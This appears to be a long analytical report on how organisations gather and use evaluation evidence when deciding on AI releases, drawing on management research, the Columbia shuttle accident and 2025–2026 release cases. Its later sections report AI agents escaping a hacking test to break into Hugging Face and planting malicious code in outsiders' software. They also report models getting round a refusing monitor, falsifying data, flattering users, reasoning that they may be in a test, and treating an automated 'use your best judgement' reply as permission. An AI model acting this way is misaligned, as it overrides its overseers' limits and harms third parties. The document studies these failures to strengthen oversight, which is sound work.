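The remedy is to write down, before running a test, what each possible result would lead to. Several works from 2026 recommend something like this. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 52 papers, calls for evaluators to name the decisions their results inform and the outcomes that would trigger particular actions, such as stopping a launch or redesigning the product. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which a team identifies what could go wrong, sets a measurable threshold for it, tests repeatedly under fixed conditions, and uses the failure rate to decide whether to deploy the system, block it, reduce its autonomy or undo a change.

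Decision-makers usually have more than two options. *R-BED* (2026) lists five: deploy, restrict, escalate to someone with more authority, fix the problem and retest, and stop. For the fifty security firms, the plan might look like this.

| Finding | Decision it serves | What each result would trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cut off a thief, including at weekends | Fifty firms or five | Release to fifty if it is always under an hour; otherwise release to five and hire more reviewers |
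| Whether suspending an account stops a running agent | Whether any firm gets access this month | If it does not, nobody gets access until engineers have fixed it |
| How many weaknesses the agent finds | What to improve in the next version | The training team studies the kinds it missed |
| Refusal rate of the public version | None for this release | Leave it out of the report |

Filling in the last column is a quick way to estimate the value of information without arithmetic. If the executive cannot fill it in, or would write the same thing for every result, the team can drop the test or at least stop presenting it as evidence about the release.

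A plan of this kind is only as good as its tests. *R-BED* warns that a record can satisfy every R-BED rule and still describe an unsafe system. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking whether an evaluation is realistic, can detect meaningful changes, concerns the particular risk, and follows sound measurement practice. An evaluation can easily fail the second check. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a comparison of two coding agents on 100 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more. If a five-point gap would change an executive's decision, such a test is too small to help her, and the team could have worked this out before running it.

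Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings. They estimated that after roughly five weeks without new scores (range one to 21), the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did around its largest measured update. Two reviewers also scored the same batches so differently that a change of reviewer hid most of the agent's improvement. An old score, or one from a new reviewer, could therefore trigger the wrong action even in a well-written plan.

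### Tests that block and tests that guide

The third finding in the table is worth having even though it would not stop the release. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Netflix, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions but that only some should be able to block a launch. A test of one debugging task may help developers fix a weakness in a coding agent. Whether that weakness should delay the launch depends on how often users would encounter it and how much damage it would do. A rare but serious failure can be enough to block a launch even if the model has improved on average.

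*Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that developers improving a model want fast tests with detailed information about errors, while tests for deployment should be conservative and cover unusual cases. Development tests are often a poor basis for a release decision, because the developers have spent months adjusting the model to do well on them. A team that has no other tests at launch may still be tempted to use them.

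It also matters which result of a blocking test would settle the question. Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, easy tests. If a model cannot exploit a security hole when testers point to the faulty lines of code, it is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, and the company may be able to skip the expensive test. Success proves much less, because real attackers get no such hints, so the company would move on to a harder and more realistic test. Hardy and colleagues' interviewees similarly rejected a model for a low score but did not accept one for a high score. Failure at an easy task is informative in both cases, but it supports releasing a model when the concern is danger and counts against buying one when it has to be useful. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably pass the easy hacking test, so it will save little time with them. A failure is reassuring only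 if the model performed as well as it could.

A test meant to guide improvement is worth nothing if the firm would make the same repairs whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito derive this mathematically but do not test it. In the firm they studied, new scores arrived about every two weeks, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that a lack of repairs held the firm back more than a lack of information, although saving up changes for a few large updates would produce the same pattern.

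If every test must serve a named decision and have an agreed response, nobody will have permission to explore without a specific question in mind. The head of safety who read forty records of her coding agent's work could not have said in advance what she was looking for. Chou and colleagues treat learning and launching as separate goals and mention experiments that companies run only to learn. A company could likewise set aside a fixed number of days for testers to use the model however they like, with no justification required beyond a note of anything odd.

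The job-interview agent provides some evidence for this. When engineers tested a new version before release, the reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the nine scores on the technical checklist barely moved. Nobody had thought to put the problem on the checklist, and it showed up only because the form also had a space for the reviewer's general impression.

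## How do an organisation's information needs differ from one person's?

When a reviewer writes a vague worry in a spare box on a form, somebody still has to pass it on to the people who decide. The lists of needs so far are written for one ideal reader, a chief executive who reads every finding, understands it, and can act on it. In a real company, the security engineer knows about the stolen passwords, the monitoring team knows about Sundays, the sales director wants the launch, and the chief executive signs. The company's staff can have every fact needed for the decision while the chief executive signs without knowing any of them.

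### How doubts get lost on the way up

Suppose the company with the fifty security firms runs the trial that the analyst asked for. A tester takes over 20 accounts without warning, and the monitoring team cuts her off within an hour in 18 cases. She records this and notes that she had no time to test at a weekend. Her manager reports that the company stops 90% of account thefts within an hour. The head of safety, who has a long report to write, writes that monitoring is effective, and the chief executive sees a green box next to "account theft".

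Nobody lied, but the chief executive doesn't know that the rate comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99% (95% confidence interval). She also doesn't know that all 20 took place on weekdays, although the weekend was the main reason for holding the trial.

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, use the term "uncertainty absorption" for when people draw a conclusion from evidence and then pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient cannot easily check the conclusion and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. The person who first turns the evidence into a conclusion, who may be quite junior, therefore has a good deal of influence.

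According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts leave out their doubts because they feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would look more precise than they can justify. The people they advise then have to guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong.

No organisation could work without some uncertainty absorption, because without summaries the chief executive would soon have too much to read. A good summary would still include the one or two facts most likely to overturn it, so this one would need a sentence about the weekend.

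More data will not always help. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel argue that a major problem for managers is lack of clarity, not lack of data. Everyone at the company may accept that the team cut off 18 of 20 thieves and still disagree about whether a thief counts as cut off if the agent carries on working. They might settle this by discussing it for half an hour, but not by reading a longer report.

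### Three explanations of the same decision

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The first treats a government as one rational person who compares the options and picks the best. The second treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations that follow their usual routines. The third treats them as the result of bargaining among people with different jobs, interests and amounts of power.

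The second account explains some things that are hard to explain with the first. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage and in the same layout it used at home, so American analysts recognised them from the air. It is hard to see why one rational planner would do both. It makes more sense if one organisation handled the shipping and another built the sites the way it always had.

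The three accounts also give different reasons why the chief executive's report contained a refusal rate for the wrong version of the model. On the first, somebody mistakenly judged the figure relevant. On the second, the evaluation team filled it in because the template has a line for a refusal rate. On the third, the sales director made sure the figure stayed because it looked good. An analyst who considers only the first account will explain to the company why the figure is irrelevant, but may still find it in the next report because nobody changed the template or spoke to the sales director.

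Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that Allison's third account understates the power of a president, who chooses many of the other players. Leaders of some AI companies have similar power. OpenAI's leaders, for example, appoint the members of the safety group that advises them. A chief executive can do more than anyone else to encourage or discourage disagreement.

### Why organisations collect information they do not use

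According to the theory in the previous section, a company should collect information only if it could change a decision enough to justify the cost. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, observed that organisations instead systematically gather more information than they use, and then ask for more. People also collect some of this information after making a decision, to justify that decision.

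Feldman and March's main explanation is that using information has become a symbol of good decision-making. A thick report is easier to see than an executive's good judgement, so the volume of information becomes a measure of competence, as the management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises their argument. Blame also matters, because after a bad outcome people criticise an executive much more readily for not ordering a test than for ordering one too many.

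There are some good reasons for this behaviour. Feldman and March also point out that organisations gather much of their information to watch for surprises, with no particular decision in mind, as the head of safety did when she read forty records of her coding agent's work. A show of careful testing may also reassure customers and regulators, and somebody may eventually read the results.

The analyst can no longer tell what people need from the information they request. An executive may ask for twelve evaluations because twelve looks thorough. The teams in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews that launched despite known problems may have been doing something similar. Asking what each result would trigger also helps here, because a result wanted only for show would trigger nothing. The analyst should ask privately, though, since few executives will admit in a meeting that they want a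 test for appearances.

### Facts that only one person knows

Even people who share a goal and talk openly often fail to combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice on the full evidence.

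In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, every member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. In one version of this split, everyone also read all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, so they could have worked out by talking that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

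Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were split among members. Discussion made matters slightly worse in the version that favoured B, raising B's support from 61% of members to 75%. The researchers had warned everyone that the others might have different information. All seven of the split-fact groups that chose A started with at least two members who preferred him.

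Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and Stasser and Titus had divided the facts so that those preferences would be wrong.

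In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 experiments of this kind. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports that they found groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. In the original experiment, the ratio was about four and a half.

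In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose an inferior option even though researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, so a lack of effort by students choosing an imaginary president probably doesn't fully explain such mistakes. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, had teams of three physicians diagnose two hypothetical patients. The physicians, too, were more likely to discuss facts that all of them knew, and brought them up earlier.

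Circulating every fact within the company may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then a written discussion containing all of it. Hardly anyone found the best candidate, even though no group was pressing them to agree. People who have already formed a view seem to give less weight to facts that contradict it. The chief executive should therefore see the engineer's worry before she decides she likes the launch. Including it in a folder of appendices the night before is probably too late.

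Disagreement may help groups make better decisions. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when half their members leaned towards B and half towards C, but found no improvement. But the later experiment in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) found that groups decided better when their members started out disagreeing, even if none of them favoured the best option. A company can also appoint somebody to argue against the favourite. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out.

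These experiments exaggerate the problem in one way, because the researchers split the facts so that each person's share would mislead them. Nobody knows how often facts are divided like this in a company. In many release decisions, the facts that everyone knows presumably support the right choice.

However, the release to the fifty firms looks like a hidden profile. Everyone at the meeting knows that the agent is good at finding weaknesses and that the firms want it. Only the security engineer knows how easily someone could steal a password. The monitoring team knows that nobody reads alarms on a Sunday, and the sales director has heard that one of the firms had a break-in last year. None of these facts would stop the launch by itself, so each person may reasonably decide that theirs isn't worth raising.

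### When information does harm

A lone decision-maker who has thought of all the possibilities cannot expect to lose by learning more, because she can always ignore what she learns. In a group, she may lose by learning more, because other people can react to what she has learned or to the fact that she learned it.

Different goals within an organisation are enough to make information harmful. Suppose two product teams are about to launch, and both know that one launch will go badly, but not which. Joint monitoring would cost each team 2 and save the unlucky team from a loss of 10, but it works only if both contribute. While neither team knows which launch will fail, each faces an average loss of 5 without monitoring, so both are willing to pay 2. Then a test reveals which launch has the fault, too late for anyone to fix it. The lucky team stops paying, the monitoring ends, and the other team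 loses 10. The test has raised the average loss per team from 2 to 5.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument about insurance in 1971. Neighbours can agree to insure one another against fire only while they don't know whose house will burn. The company's chief executive could order both teams to pay. The test would then do no harm, because the company would again be acting as a single decision-maker.

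Fear of blame can have a similar effect on one person. Take the accurate test from the previous section, which was worth 3.32 to the company, and suppose the executive cares about her own position. As before, a safe release is worth 10 to her and holding the model back is worth 2. A disaster is worth −10 to her if it came without warning, because she can say nobody could have known, and −100 if it came after a recorded alarm.

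1. Without the test, she releases the model and expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.
2. If she orders the test and it raises an alarm, she has to hold the model back. Overall she expects 0.135 × 2 + 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 8.72.

The test therefore leaves her 0.28 worse off, so she would rather not order it. All of the harm comes from the record, because if she could read the result in secret, she would release the model either way and the test would neither help nor hurt her.

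The company could fix this by increasing her penalty for a disaster she had no warning of. If that penalty were more than 17, she would order the test. But if the company punishes ignorance too severely, it will get the executive Feldman and March describe, who orders every test she can think of and keeps the reports to protect herself.

### The Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. During the launch on 16 January, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on the way down. Engineers on the ground had known about the strike for two weeks and had wanted a better look at the wing.

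Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. According to a NASA teaching case on the accident (NASA, 2011), none of the 12 ground camera sites had caught a clear image of the impact or the damage. Bob Page, who led the group studying the films, asked a senior manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I*, published that August, counts this as the first of three requests and lists at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage.

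Over the weekend, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage with a program called Crater. It predicted that the foam had dug deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage and didn't account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. But nobody had tested Crater on debris larger than three cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times that size. The engineer who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

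The wing's front edge was made of panels of a different material. For these, the engineers relied on old tests with ice, which suggested that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of their scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody fully explained these assumptions to the mission's managers. This is a clear case of uncertainty absorption.

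The engineers knew how uncertain they were. On 21 January the team assessing the damage agreed to request pictures, and its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a manager in his own engineering department to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" This was the third request. The second had come earlier that day, when a manager at the main shuttle contractor, whose staff were on the team, telephoned another senior manager, Lambert Austin. None of the requests went through the official chain of command. Because Rocha's went through the engineering department, the mission's managers tended to see it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

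Austin called a Defense Department office on 21 January, and Hale called another department representative the next morning. The military began to look into taking the pictures. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team. In the board's reconstruction, Ham then asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them knew of one. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known the damage team wanted pictures, but she had never asked the team, whose job was to analyse the strike.

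That afternoon the engineers discussed whether they had a "mandatory need", because a manager had told their other co-chair that they had to have one. When the board later asked what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was bad. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

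Ham said at a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If that had been true, the pictures would have had no value in the sense of the previous section, but nobody had checked. A later NASA study for the board concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew, though with difficulty. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good military pictures were, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

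Goals also differed. Ham was due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would delay if the rationale for flying with foam losses proved unsound. After reading the rationale NASA had accepted in October, she emailed her boss that it was "lousy then and still is". The board thought her attention had already moved from the danger to Columbia to the consequences for the next flight.

The need for pictures was only partly unperceived, because the engineers asked for them three times. Senior managers wrote to one another on 22 January about whether foam could do fatal damage, and Austin replied that it could. The board concluded that these managers were asking the right question but that they did little to get the answer. Even if Linda Ham had been given a perfect list of the information she needed, including the pictures, she might still have cancelled the request for them after four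 colleagues told her that nobody required them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote, in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It also criticised the safety staff who were supposed to provide an independent check, writing that their silence undermined oversight. NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request for pictures and left the matter to the shuttle's managers. The board made these judgements knowing how the flight had ended. A manager in January 2003 had many other problems to deal with, and foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one flight in ten without a disaster.

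### What the analyst has to add

Ham asked the wrong people because she did not know who had the facts. An organisation's information requirements should therefore name who holds each fact as well as who needs it. At the AI company, the entry for weekend cover would name someone on the monitoring team, so the chief executive could call that person instead of asking four directors whether they had heard of a problem.

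The analyst must also find out who can stop the release or a test, and whether those people know they can. Rocha's team bypassed the mission's chain of command, largely because the managers in it had taken little part in the team's work, so the request did not go directly to the people who could grant it. A body also cannot use its power to object if nobody tells it what is happening. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the company's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. ChatGPT was a new way to use a kind of model that OpenAI already offered, which may be why nobody thought the board needed to know.

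Unclear authority can also hold up a useful system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools for a large public school system, one of which estimates children's body measurements from photographs. The team had a first version of that tool within two months, but took more than six further months to collect data from additional schools because it had to negotiate approval and access at each one. The paper recommends that institutions decide in advance who has authority to approve a system, limit it to a pilot or refuse it, and that they keep an audit trail. Its evidence comes from only two projects, and it studied organisations that use AI rather than companies that develop it.

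Someone should also look for dissent before the decision, because people like Rocha may write down their objections but not send them. Asking at the end of a meeting whether anyone objects isn't enough. Before the meeting, the analyst could ask each expert separately what they would decide and what worries them most, and pass on the answers that differ. This would also bring out facts that only one person knows, before the group has a preferred option to defend.

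Whoever writes a summary should list the most important things it leaves out. For Crater, the list needed only one line, saying that nobody had tested the program on anything close to that size. The person who did the original work should check the list, since a manager two levels up may not know what was left out.

Finally, a regulator, a court or next year's head of safety may later have to judge the decision without having been there. Daft and Weick observe that organisations preserve knowledge as people come and go, but they can do so only if somebody records it. A later reviewer needs to know what information the decision-makers had, what they asked for and did not get, and why. In the example of the executive who fears blame, a record of refused tests would make it harder for the executive to use ignorance as an excuse.

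An organisation's information needs fit naturally into the fourth phase of cognitive work analysis, social organisation and cooperation analysis. The analyst marks each item in the abstraction hierarchy and the decision ladder, which come from the first two phases, with the people who can do it or who know about it. Vicente's criteria for dividing up the work include skill, information, time, the need to communicate, and rules such as requiring one person to check another's work.

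On the ladder for the fifty firms, the evaluators gather the facts at step 2, the head of safety judges what they mean at step 3, the chief executive weighs the options at step 5, and the account engineers open the accounts at step 8. At each handover, the analyst asks what information one person passes to the next and what they leave out. The completed record for two of the findings might look like this.

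| What to record | Time to cut off a thief | Whether suspension stops a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the facts | The tester, and the monitoring team for weekend cover | The engineers who built the account system |
| Who can stop the release over it | Only the chief executive; the head of safety advises | The chief executive, and the engineers, who can decline to open the accounts |
| Who disagrees | The security engineer, who thinks the team can watch five firms at most | Nobody yet, but only one person has looked |
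| What the summary leaves out | All 20 trials took place on weekdays | The test covered only short tasks |
| What a later reviewer can check | The log of each trial, and the reason for skipping the weekend | The commands the tester ran, and a list of tasks not tried |

The chief executive could read this in two minutes, and the entry about weekdays would probably stop her from accepting the green box. Filling it in for every finding would take too long, so the analyst should do so only for the few that could change the decision.

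This phase was designed to divide work among people who want the same thing, and it has no obvious place to record what the sales director wants. The analyst can ask about interests in interviews, but people may not answer frankly, and charting everyone's motives would make the analyst unpopular. The analyst may only need to record what each person stands to gain or lose from a delay, which is usually common knowledge.

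Hardly anyone has studied how findings travel through AI companies. At a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called for more research on the various people and decision-making loops around an AI system. For most of these points, the best available evidence therefore comes from studies of spacecraft, students and physicians, and AI companies may differ. They are younger than NASA was and probably less formal, so an engineer may find it easier to message the chief executive. They also release models much more often than NASA launched shuttles, which leaves less time to ask around.

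A record of dissent can end up in court. If a released model does serious harm, a lawyer for the victims will want to read the column headed "Who disagrees", so the company's own lawyers may advise people to leave it blank. Employees may also keep quiet if their names appear next to objections that turn out to be wrong. The company could record the argument without the name, but that would make it harder for the chief executive to call the person and ask what they meant.

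## What did the people deciding on recent AI releases know, and what did they lack?

AI companies rarely disclose who objected to a release. After a mistake, though, they sometimes explain fairly frankly what they knew and what they overlooked, and they now acknowledge many gaps in the documents they publish with their largest models. These accounts help explain four decisions made between April 2025 and November 2026. Because the companies wrote most of them, the accounts are a better guide to failings that became public than to ones that did not.

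### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (eager to please). It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

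OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May and expected this one to be fairly subtle, so its decision-makers had some reason to think they knew what to ask. The results looked good in automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

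None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not part of the release process.

The user trial was poorly suited to filling this gap, although it seemed to fill it. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial's measures included ratings of the same kind. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained to win their approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering. An analyst drawing an abstraction hierarchy might have caught this by asking what evidence, apart from users' ratings, showed that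 a model users liked was also good for them.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few testers felt it was "slightly off". It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The decision-makers did not know what the testers' remark meant. It described no particular harm, and nobody had a measurement of the problem to weigh against the trial results. An afternoon spent reading the testers' conversations with the model might have told them enough. This is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may well find many harmless updates slightly off too.

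The decision-makers also seem to have underestimated how much people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI writes that this use had grown a lot over the previous year and had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Praising a user's rash decision may do much more harm than praising a bad poem, so how much sycophancy mattered depended on what people used ChatGPT for, which the decision-makers could not learn by testing the model.

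After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. Previously, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. The commitment doesn't specify how strong testers' impressions must be to block a launch, so decision-makers could still disagree about what to do when testers say a model seems "slightly off".

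### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of its hacking tests. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found the agents had also built their own message board.

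ExploitGym was designed to measure how well a model could hack, not what an agent would do to the systems around it when it could not solve its task by the permitted route. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had studied parts of this problem. Its list of publications shows that in March it published a test of whether agents can break out of sealed environments. In the same month as the break-in, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its hacking tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, as 12.6%. AISI therefore had evidence about both agents' ability to escape and their tendency to break rules, but the second finding came too late to serve as a warning.

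OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This implies that the agents were running without them. If so, the company's own experiments had weaker safeguards than its public products, and decision-makers lacked information about internal use, which they can easily forget to treat as a release.

Other organisations had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during its tests, after a mistake left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own testing, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the hacking attempts that independent testers found had succeeded.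 Anyone who orders a hacking test now needs to know whether it is safe to run. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers who run its riskier evaluations.

OpenAI also used details of the incident to form questions about its next model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for both Sol and Astra without the safeguards that normally apply when customers use them.

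| Question after the incident | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| When the task is extremely hard, does the model attack a decoy outside it? | In 55.4% of runs | Never |
| Does it speculate about other agents and how to contact them? | In 43% of a sample of runs | In under 4% |
| If it finds a message board, does it follow improper instructions there? | In 52% of runs | Never |

Two days before the release, OpenAI had given the first figure for Sol as 56%. Astra solved only 1.3% of these tasks legitimately, so it had many opportunities to cheat. But the test used only two kinds of decoy. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that a rate of zero did not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

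### Astra's hacking ability, August to September 2026

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's hacking ability is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessment, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

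The company then needed better evidence because its existing test was no longer informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in browser software, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. Astra's training data probably included some of the answers, which evaluators call contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and found two previously unreported flaws in the process.

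OpenAI's experts also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the released version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If nobody had checked, the decision-makers would have received a finding about the wrong product, like the refusal rate in the example of the fifty security firms.

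Some evidence suggested that Astra had not reached the Critical level. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

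Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a result that came out three months after the release. Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed, at a typical cost of $429, while Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The result would probably have changed little in September, since OpenAI was already treating Astra as Critical. It was more useful to businesses that have to defend their own networks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to revisit their risk assessments.

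### Would Astra stay within its limits?

A model with these abilities can do harm without a malicious user, so the decision-makers also needed to know how Astra behaved when working on its own. OpenAI's results mostly supported release. In a test that the company built after Astra's training, a second model refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In another test built after training, Sol continued despite a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

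Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors, tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% of Apollo's samples, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. A model that detects a possible test may behave better than usual. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo told the decision-makers that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

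*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident and much less in realistic settings. The post infers that OpenAI had trained away particular faults without fixing their cause. This worry is reasonable, but there are other explanations. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks for its decoy test, and Sol did very badly on them, which left the most room for improvement. The company also says that it did not build training exercises with decoys specifically to target this test or reproduce the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, which may have improved Astra's behaviour on this test too. The post also says that minor misbehaviour was almost as common in Astra as in Sol, but the system card reports it in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

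### The AI Security Institute's findings on Astra

AISI tested Astra before the release, and OpenAI's system card of 3 September included AISI's early results. AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the release, with a more realistic simulation and a comparison with older models.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders' software to solve its task, as agents had done in a real incident during AISI's own testing. The researchers placed the model partway through a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left an internet connection open by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nobody was harmed, and AISI switched off the filters that would normally block hacking.

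Astra tried to plant malicious code in outsiders' software in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it requested permission at least once in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Companies that leave agents running unattended need to know this because their own systems may send similar replies.

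On release day, OpenAI's decision-makers knew that Astra sometimes did these things. The system card reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The card gave no figure for Sol on this test, while OpenAI's safety overview of the same day described Astra as better aligned than Sol. On the behaviour AISI measured, Astra turned out to be more than four times as bad as Sol. Clearer instructions also look less effective in the later report. With an added line that put anything not listed off limits, Astra still carried out the most serious kind of attack in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50, though these runs came only from the ten worst scenarios.

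The main doubt is whether Astra attacked because it had detected that the targets were simulated. This possibility often appeared in its reasoning, sometimes as a reason to go ahead. But Astra also pointed to flaws in the simulation that did not exist. Once it miscounted the characters in a string and treated the error as a sign that the text was fake. If detecting the simulation were the main cause, greater realism should have reduced the attacks, yet the overall attack rate was higher in the later, more realistic tests than in the early ones. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because AISI may have counted attacks differently or changed other things at the same time.

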